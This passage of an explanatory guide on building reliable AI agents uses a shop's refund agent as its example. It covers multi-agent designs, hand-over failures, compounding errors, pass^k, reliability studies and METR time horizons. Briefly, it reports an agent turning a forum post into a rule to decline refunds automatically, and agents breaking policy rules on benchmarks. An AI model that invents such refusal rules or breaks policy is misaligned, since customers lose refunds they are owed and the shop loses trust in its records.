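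The comparison with a human worker becomes misleading once the agent is at work. Twenty clerks who read an unclear gift-card rule will understand it in different ways and may notice that they disagree, whereas twenty copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to make the same mistake. This also makes it less useful to have one copy check another. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% still get through. Copies don't always agree, but they do share the errors that come from a rule the model consistently misreads.

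A clerk also learns from experience, and after 200 complaints about the same lamp knows that the shade cracks in transit. The agent handles the next complaint as if it were the first, unless someone has put that information in its procedure or it has a store of past cases. An agent can draw the wrong lesson from such a store. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes scenarios in which an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and does the same for customers who signed for theirs, or turns a forum post about dishonest customers into a rule for declining refunds automatically. A person at the shop should approve any lesson before it goes into the procedure, especially since self-written skills did so badly in the *SkillsBench* experiment.

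Finally, an employee can be held accountable for a decision. A clerk who ignores the refund policy may get a warning or lose the job, and knowing this affects how the clerk works. The shop can switch an agent off, but the agent has no job or money to lose and can't compensate anyone. The configuration names an owner at the top because a person has to be accountable for what the agent does.

### When the model or the policy changes

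A configuration that works can fail after an apparent improvement to the system. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents. The experiments on roles and skills suggest why. The same kind of role prompt made the Qwen models' answers much more expert but did nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and skills raised scores by 4 to 26 points depending on the model and harness. With the same skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of Li and colleagues' tasks in Claude Code but 53.1% in another harness, OpenHands. An update to the operational layer is therefore also a reason to rerun the tests.

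The refund worker's configuration specifies an exact model version so that its behaviour doesn't change unnoticed. Providers eventually withdraw old versions, so this only gives the shop time to prepare. Before switching, the shop can run both versions on the same test cases and review every case where the outcomes differ. Two versions with the same pass rate may fail on different complaints, and a new failure that pays the wrong person matters more than a corrected typo in a ticket.

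It also helps to record which configuration produced each decision. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) gives sample records with the agent's version, the exact model version and a digital fingerprint of the reference file. In one example, a support agent refuses a refund because the order is outside a 14-day period. If the customer complains a month later, such a record shows which policy file the agent had read.

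If the shop shortens its own return period from 30 days to 14, it has to change the policy file, the `check_policy` tool and the tests' expected results together. If it forgets the tests, an agent that correctly refuses a refund after 20 days will fail them, and someone may restore the old rule to make them pass.

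## Dividing a task among several agents

The refund worker does all six steps itself. The shop could instead divide the search, the policy check and the payment among three specialized agents. In experiments so far, dividing a task has helped most when agents can work on the parts separately, and it has often made results worse when each step depends on the one before. The steps of a refund depend on one another, so the shop has little to gain from splitting them, but a second agent that checks the first agent's work may be worth its cost.

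### Five arrangements

Suppose the shop also wants to know why so many lamps arrive broken. The answer may lie in the customers' complaints, the couriers' delivery records or the supplier's packaging.

| Arrangement | How it would investigate the lamps | What passes between agents |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Reads all three sources in turn | Nothing |
| Independent agents | Each reads one source, and software merges their answers | Nothing until the end |
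| Orchestrator with workers | A lead agent assigns the sources, reads the workers' reports and may send them back for more | Assignments and reports |
| Agents that talk directly | All three exchange findings over several rounds until they agree | Messages from each agent to all the others |
| Mixture | An orchestrator assigns the work, and the workers can also message each other | All of these |

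*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares these five and calls the last four independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid. An agent that uses tools or criticises its own draft still counts as one agent.

### What a hand-over loses

Each agent has its own context window, so it works only from what it looks up and what the other agents send it. An agent that has read 200 complaints about broken lamps will pass on a summary, and might report only that most shades cracked in transit. If nearly all the broken lamps came from one warehouse and the summary omits this, the agent with the courier records can't connect the damage to that warehouse.

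The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists four kinds of failure when one agent hands work to another: data gap, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gap. When agents process a refund, for example, the message might omit that the customer paid by gift card, "the lamp" might be taken to mean one from a different order, $80 might arrive as 80 cents, or the receiving agent might lack the tool to open a photo.

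Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical argument for why hand-overs cost something. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything one agent has in its context window, and *M* the message it writes for the next agent. Because *M* is made from *C*, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

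where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent that sees only the message therefore can't do better, even at its best, than an agent that makes perfect use of the whole context.

Real models don't make perfect use of a long context, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team may do better than a single agent that handles its context badly enough. The argument also depends on no agent adding information during the task, but a worker that searches the courier's records brings back facts that were never in the first agent's context.

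Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts, giving the single agent and each team the same number of tokens for thinking. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct, and the best kind of team, in which agents debate, averaged 38.0%. With more tokens, the single agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best. Teams did better with 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for any useful reasoning. The test also covered only answering questions in text, which is a narrower job than looking things up and acting on them.

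### A controlled comparison

Kim and colleagues, who work mainly at Google and MIT, tested the five arrangements on tasks that need tools and many steps. They kept the prompts and tools the same across arrangements and aimed to give each the same computing budget. The teams had three workers each. The latest version of their paper covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, with models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

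| Benchmark | One agent | Orchestrator with workers | Lowest and highest reported change for any team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 62% | −11% to +6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 52% | 51% | −15% to −2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34% | 28% | −19% to +2% |
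| PlanCraft (planning in a game) | 57% | 28% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to one agent's score, so the 81% for finance means a rise of 28 percentage points.

In the finance tasks, one agent could read news about regulation, another could read a company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on its operations, all without waiting for one another. PlanCraft tasks instead involve crafting items from the game Minecraft. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the grid and crafting the wall. The team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory.

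Kim and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to coordination overhead. One agent took 7.2 turns on average, workers under an orchestrator took 27.7, and the mixture took 44.3. When the budget is fixed, messages between agents leave less of it for the task.

The second mechanism is error amplification. With independent agents, a worker's mistake goes straight into the merged answer, whereas an orchestrator has a chance to catch it. Kim and colleagues put the amplification at 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times with an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of the increase in failed tasks. Across the six benchmarks, a single agent failed 53% of tasks and independent agents failed 63%, about 1.2 times as many. The software joined the independent agents' answers without comparing them or taking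 a vote, so it was bound to let errors through.

Several figures have changed since the first version, which Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, summarise for Google.

| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations and benchmarks | 180 on four | 260 on six |
| Finance gain with an orchestrator | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| PlanCraft losses | 39–70% | 39–70% |
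| Variation in success that their formula predicts | 51% | 37% |
| Error amplification | 17.2 and 4.4 | The same, but with no significant effect on success once the formula includes other measures |

Kim and colleagues still report that the formula correctly predicts the best arrangement for a task in 87% of held-out cases, which seems optimistic. The capability of the model, the number of tools and the number of agents already predict 36% of the variation, and all the measures of coordination together add only about one percentage point. For three newer models, the formula predicted each time that the mixed arrangement would be best, but it never was.

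They also describe a ceiling, where extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, and they call this their most robust result. But their strictest test mostly supports a different finding, that teams do well on the same tasks a single agent does well. In that test, the term that directly measures whether extra agents help less on such tasks is no longer significant.

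The comparison also didn't fully control for budget, because a single agent could take at most ten steps, while three workers under an orchestrator could take up to 45 between them. Some of the finance gain may therefore come from extra work. Independent agents, which didn't coordinate, showed a 57% improvement, compared with 81% for the team with an orchestrator, which also suggests that extra work contributed. The difference in budget doesn't easily explain the PlanCraft losses, because the teams did worse despite having more steps.

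### Anthropic and Cognition

In June 2025, two companies published seemingly opposite advice one day apart. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature in which Claude researches a question on the web. A lead agent makes a plan, saves it outside its context window and starts three to five workers, which search at the same time. After they report back, the lead agent may start more workers. Another agent adds the citations at the end.

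A multi-agent system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided the search among its agents and found the answer, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

The team used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about 4 times for one agent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. The company takes this as support for its design, because separate context windows let a system spend more tokens usefully. The result could equally mean that one agent with four times the tokens would close much of the gap, but Anthropic doesn't report that comparison. One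 agent would still take longer, since running searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

Yan (2025) makes the opposing case in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, written for Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin. Yan imagines two agents building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One misunderstands its job and makes a background in the style of Super Mario, while the other makes a bird that doesn't move as it should. A third agent then has to combine their work. Giving both agents the full original task doesn't solve the problem, because each still makes choices the other can't see, such as the visual style. Yan concludes that agents should share their full histories, and that the simplest way to do this is to have one agent carry out all the steps in order.

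The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Anthropic warns against using teams for tasks in which agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, which it says includes most programming. Yan had no objection to a helper that answers a well-defined question and writes no code. Agents can look up the boards of different companies independently, but an agent drawing a bird has to match the background another agent is drawing. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether each agent can finish its part without knowing what the others decide. The finance and PlanCraft tasks differ in the same way.

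Even a separable task needs careful instructions. When Anthropic's lead agent assigned research on "the semiconductor shortage", one worker investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both researched supply chains in 2025. Anthropic now has the lead agent give every worker a goal, an output format, suggested sources and clear limits. Early versions also started as many as 50 workers for simple questions, so Anthropic added instructions on how much effort to put into each kind of question.

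In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) revises earlier advice and says that several agents can contribute as long as only one makes changes. At Cognition, a separate agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The review works best when the reviewer hasn't seen Devin's earlier work. Yan thinks this is partly because the reviewer has a short, clean context and partly because it can question instructions that Devin accepted. The bug figures are the vendor's own, and they don't show how many false alarms the reviewer raised or how many bugs both agents missed.

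Devin can now also manage other Devins on large projects. This took more work than Cognition expected, because manager agents acted as if the workers had information they had never been given, and workers didn't pass on discoveries that affected the other agents. Yan still regards large groups of agents that negotiate freely as mostly a distraction.

### Does talking to each other help?

*MASTraceBench* (2026), which tracks how agents' proposals change as they interact, also supports Yan's doubts about free discussion. Weaker agents moved towards the best initial proposal but seldom improved on it. On one task, 3.5% of final proposals agreed under one method, compared with 58.2% under an interactive debate.

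*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) isolates the performance lost to collaboration by pairing models on tasks that each can solve alone, so that any shortfall must come from working together. It finds that the loss varies. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. One of the constraints it places on a team is the limited number of reports that fit in an agent's context window.

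There is no agreed best team size either. Kim and colleagues found that, with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when teams built applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. But total token use kept rising as teams grew, and lower token use per agent doesn't show that the software was better.

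### How teams fail

The most widely used list of failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). In an early version, six experts examined runs from seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and derived the categories from the logs instead of starting with a list. For the conference version, the team built the categories from a close reading of 150 logs. They then used a language model, which they had checked against human labels, to sort a larger set of logs (1,642, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026).

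The result is 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares below, which are from the early version with seven frameworks. The examples apply the groups to the shop.

| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 41.8% | An agent ignores the rule against store credit |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | An agent disregards another's warning about a gift card |
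| Checking the result | 21.3% | An agent approves a refund without looking at the payment |

Only the failures in the middle group require more than one agent. A single agent can also ignore its instructions or stop too early, so the list shows what goes wrong in teams but not how much of it was caused by dividing the task. The shares also depend on which frameworks and tasks the researchers chose.

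*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues, who argued that better models alone wouldn't remove these failures, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. Their data came from models as old as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Yan reports that newer models are much better at summarising their context for others, which should reduce some hand-over failures. Even so, Cognition still had to fix its managers' false assumptions by hand.

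Later researchers have mostly extended the list. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied it to agents that investigate problems and found that failures of checking strongly predicted a failed task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep private information. For example, if the shop's agent had to arrange a return with a courier's agent, it might never discover that the courier could collect the lamp from the customer's home. The original list does not include this kind of failure because the agents it was based on shared a workspace.

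### A second agent for the refund policy

WorkBench is the closest of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks to the shop's work, with tasks such as sending emails and updating customer records. The best team of agents did only 6% better on WorkBench than a single agent. Giving each step of the refund to a different agent would also add hand-overs, and the order number and amount have to stay correct through each one.

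A policy checker is a better candidate, provided it gets the right information. Suppose a customer has bought the same lamp twice. One arrived three days ago and the other, which is broken, arrived 40 days ago. The refund worker picks the recent order by mistake and asks the checker whether the policy covers a damaged lamp that arrived three days ago. The checker correctly answers yes, and the shop refunds the wrong order. If the checker had read the customer's message and looked up her orders itself, it might have noticed the second lamp.

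| Refund worker's mistake | Checker sees only the worker's summary | Checker reads the message, orders and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the wrong order | Repeats it | Can catch it |
| Overlooks a gift-card payment | Repeats it | Can catch it |
| Misreads an unclear rule | May repeat it | May repeat it, especially if it uses the same model |

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real failure of the first kind. In a chain of agents estimating a probability, the later ones answered confidently without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. If the shop's checker objects, the case should therefore go to a clerk, so the two agents don't talk each other into a payment.

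Yan's experience suggests giving the checker the original records but not the refund worker's reasoning. The benefit will probably be smaller than in programming, because a refund takes only seven model calls, while the first agent on a programming task may have worked for hours and filled its context window. Rewriting the unclear rule in the policy would help more than adding another agent to read it.

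In the earlier hypothetical example, code checks miss errors in 3.3% of cases. Each error a checker catches saves $54, so catching them all would save $1.80 per case. If the checker costs $0.50 per case, it has to catch about 28% of these errors to pay for itself, and more if it also raises false alarms. The shop can measure the share it catches before using it by putting wrong orders and overlooked gift cards into some of its 150 test cases and counting how many the checker finds.

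## How reliably multi-step tasks are completed

The refund worker needs about seven model calls to settle a complaint, and a mistake in any of them can send the wrong amount to the wrong person. An agent can therefore get nearly every step right and fail a noticeable share of its tasks. Its average success rate also doesn't show whether it fails on the same complaints each time or on different ones, which affects how the shop can protect itself.

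### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, the steps don't affect one another, and the task fails if any step fails. A two-step task then succeeds with probability *p* × *p*, and an *n*-step task succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Success rate per step | 7 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 93% | 82% | 37% |
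| 99.9% | 99.3% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |

In the earlier cost example, the shop could skip the clerk's check only if the agent failed in fewer than about 1 in 45 cases. Each refund takes seven calls, so each call would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time, or fail roughly once in 310 calls.

By the same formula, the success rate falls to *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right falls to a 50% success rate after 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right does so after 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from this. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which looks trivial on a test of single steps, here makes the tasks an agent can finish ten times as long.

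### Why real runs differ from the formula

The formula assumes that errors are never repaired. In a real run, the operational layer may reject a malformed order number, and the model may correct it on the next call. If the system detects and repairs nine out of ten errors, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Specific error messages and a final check of the payment, ticket and email are therefore worth the effort.

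Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent judges the refund policy correctly 90% of the time and gets each of the other six calls right 99.9% of the time. Then 89.5% of refunds succeed. Halving the policy errors would raise this to 94.4%, while making the other six calls perfect would raise it only to 90%.

Finally, errors tend to cluster in the same runs, because one wrong order number spoils every later step that uses it. For the same average step accuracy, clustered errors spoil fewer runs than independent ones. In the extreme case, where every bad run gets all seven calls wrong, an agent with 99% of its calls right would complete 99% of refunds, compared with 93% if errors were independent. The shop therefore can't calculate how many refunds will succeed from average step accuracy and has to test whole runs.

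### A test of execution alone

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks even when they don't have to plan. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake, so the error rate must have risen as the task went on.

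To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the history with correct or incorrect ones. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text was part of the problem. Very large models barely had this difficulty. But every model, including the largest, made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

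Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, but it makes recovery harder. Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting models without that training to reason step by step didn't prevent it. Removing earlier turns from the history helped these models, but telling them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. An agent that has gone wrong may therefore do better if it restarts from a clean record of what has happened than if it continues with all its failed attempts in view.

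Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of numbers each model could add up in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 9,750 additions.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a well-designed operational layer would do the sums in code. The task also has only one correct next step at each point, while an agent often has to choose among many. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on their test is necessary but not sufficient for success on real long tasks. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including WebShop, which simulates online shopping.

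### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Because a model's output varies between runs, an agent may settle a complaint correctly once and get the same complaint wrong the next time. Researchers summarise repeated attempts with *pass@k*, the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* runs of the same task, and *pass^k*, the probability that it succeeds in all *k*. Both are averaged over the tasks in a test.

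Two agents can each succeed 80% of the time in different ways. A steady agent always solves the same 80% of complaints and always fails on the rest, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any complaint each time it tries.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | Over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |
| Eight different complaints, picked at random, all settled correctly | 17% | 17% |

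The last row shows that both agents are equally likely to handle eight unrelated complaints without a mistake. This differs from pass^8, which measures how likely an agent is to succeed in all eight attempts at the same task.

pass@k suits programming, where an agent can write eight solutions and automated tests can pick one that works. A shop can't pay eight refunds and keep the best one, so pass^k is more informative there.

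To estimate pass^k for a task, researchers run it *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then work out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes:

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 54%.

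The shop needs different precautions for each agent. If the steady agent fails on every gift-card payment, the shop's tests will reveal this and the shop can send all such cases to a clerk. The erratic agent could get any refund wrong, so the shop could have it make each decision twice and pay only when the decisions match. Both would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4%, so at least 94% of the payments would be correct and about a third of the cases would go to a clerk. This wouldn't help with the steady agent, which would make the same mistake twice.

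### Customer service in τ-bench

pass^k comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, who developed a test of customer-service agents at Sierra. The retail part contains 115 tasks such as cancellations, returns and exchanges, with invented records for 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools and a written policy. A language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for the cheapest versions, but would settle for whichever option saves more money.

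An agent succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and its messages contain the required information, so grading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Yao and colleagues point out that a faulty run can still pass, such as one where the agent processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, completed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline ones. Its chance of completing a retail task in all eight of eight attempts (pass^8) was just under 25%. That is between the 2% expected of an agent with a 61% chance on every task and the 61% expected of one that always completes the same 61% of tasks and always fails the rest.

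Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failed retail runs. In 55%, the agent used a wrong value in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In one of these, a customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with a mains adapter, and the agent failed to find the only lamp in stock that met the request. In another 25%, the agent made a wrong decision, often because it misunderstood a rule, and in 19% it handled only part of a request.

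When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the instructions, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 4.4 percentage points on the retail tasks but by 22.4 on the airline tasks, where the rules are more complicated and harder to guess. Much of its success in retail therefore came from common sense, so an agent might not do as well in a shop with unusual rules.

These scores are more than two years old, but researchers still use the benchmark and its measure. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a later version, τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecoms tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as a caller might restart a router when technical support asks. Another extension, τ-trait, varies the customers' behaviour and adds telehealth. *CAST* (2026) uses pass^k to measure success on both τ-trait and the original benchmark.

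### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), is the broadest study of how dependable agents are. It draws on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers also ask how a system fails and how much damage it can do. It divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all.

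| Dimension | What it covers | Example for the refund worker |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar steps and cost about the same | A complaint gets the same decision each time |
| Robustness | Whether success holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the request has different wording | "The lamp's in bits" works as well as "the item arrived damaged" |
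| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | It reports low confidence when it has picked the wrong order |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are | It doesn't refund more than the customer paid |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because another team had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

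Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the names and formats of data fields, and made tools fail. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task and had GPT-4o check the logs for broken rules. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

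Accuracy rose steadily over roughly two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that steady behaviour is easier with τ-bench's fixed set of tools than on the open web.

#### Consistency

Outcome consistency, the measure closest to pass^k, remained low for all the models. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

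| Successful runs out of five | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 |

An agent that always fails gets the same perfect consistency score as one that always succeeds, so the score is meaningful only alongside accuracy. It can also fall when an agent improves. If an old model failed a task five times out of five and a new one solves it four times out of five, the score drops from 1 to 0.36. This may partly explain why consistency barely rose over time and why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think repeated failure accounts for some high scores on GAIA's hardest questions.

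The measure also gives somewhat inflated scores with only five runs per task, because a few runs often agree by luck. The erratic agent's true score is 0.36, but five runs would give 0.49 on average. An early version of the paper described this calculation incorrectly, and the published version corrects it.

Recent models that solved many of the tasks still often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others, so repeated failure can't be the whole explanation. They tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order, and on GAIA the cost of repeating a task varied widely. The order matters little to the shop if the refund is right, but variation in the order can make the records harder to audit.

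#### Robustness

Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed. The test software interfered with 20% of calls, usually by simulating a timeout or a server error. But the code in the paper then tries to recover up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. The high scores therefore don't show that an agent can handle a payment service that fails often. The test also doesn't appear to include a payment that goes through but whose confirmation is lost.

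Models also handled changed data formats well. Both measures were already close to their maximum, so the two-ninths of the overall score they make up had little room to improve.

Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think a misunderstanding does more damage when an agent can choose from many search strategies than when it has a short list of tools. This is a reason to limit the refund worker's tools, since customers word complaints differently.

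#### Predictability

An agent is well calibrated if its reported confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds in, for instance, 80% of the cases in which it reports 80% confidence. Recent models, especially Anthropic's, are noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones. But if an agent handling a shop's refunds reports 80% confidence for every refund and succeeds in 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated and the shop still can't tell which refunds to check.

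The shop can limit a clerk's review to doubtful cases only if the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. On GAIA, discrimination hadn't clearly improved, and it had worsened in some of the newest models. On τ-bench, it had generally improved, but from a poor start. For most models, accepting only the highest-confidence answers worked no better than picking answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The shop therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's confidence to decide when to involve a clerk, and a rule based on the amount or type of payment is safer.

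#### Safety

Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation across all models was a wrong amount, such as an incorrect charge or refund. The refund worker's price rule largely prevents such errors. The results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which could have missed some violations or flagged harmless behaviour.

### Would better models make this unnecessary?

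Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately unless an agent is perfectly accurate, which current agents aren't on realistic tasks. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report full confidence every time. But two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a known set of tasks that its users can avoid, while the other fails on different tasks each time. An agent can also do very well on the standard wording of a test and badly when the wording changes.

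The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises, because high accuracy leaves less room for inconsistency. With an average success rate of 80%, an agent's outcome consistency can be as low as 0.36, but at 98% it can't be below 0.92. The erratic agent's pass^8 would be 85% at a 98% success rate, compared with 17% at 80%. For simple refunds, where an agent may come close to perfect, improving accuracy could solve most of the problem. It may not solve the problem of robustness, because an agent that succeeds on 98% of the shop's test complaints could still do worse on complaints with unfamiliar wording.

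The study by Rabanser and colleagues is also limited because it used one harness per benchmark and only 26 airline tasks. They set the models to choose the most likely token wherever the provider allowed it, which probably made the results more consistent than in ordinary use. They also didn't test later models such as Claude Fable 5. Still, their recommendations distinguish assistants from autonomous agents in a way that fits the shop calculation. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when nobody does.

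### What a time horizon measures

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how reliably agents complete tasks of different lengths, based on how long the tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals first attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Agents are often several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

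On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. If the agent were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its chance of finishing a task of *t* minutes would be 0.5<sup>*t*/289</sup>. This equals 80% when

*t* = 289 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 93 minutes.

The measured 27 minutes is less than a third of that. Opus 4.5 failed more of the short tasks and completed more of the long ones than the constant-failure model predicts, so length alone doesn't explain which tasks it failed. An agent may fail a short task because it lacks one skill, yet complete a long task made up of many steps it does well.

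In METR's tests, GPT-5 was also much closer to the steady agent than the formula for independent steps would suggest. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Over six attempts at each task between 90 minutes and three hours long, it solved roughly a third of the tasks every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, it would have solved only about 2% of the tasks all six times.

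The choice of horizon can change which model looks better. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, had a shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.5 but a slightly longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. The 80% horizon is the better guide for work that nobody reviews, but an 80% success rate is still far below the nearly 98% the shop needs. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.5 to 98% would give a task of about half a minute, though that is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish horizons at such high success rates because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

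The 50% figures are uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 289-minute estimate ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11% and the one for GPT-5 by 55%. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a mistake in the analysis then lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on METR's data file as accessed on 6 October 2026, puts the estimate for Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

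Newer models have reached the limits of METR's test. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR had logged no further update when Metavert read the data file.

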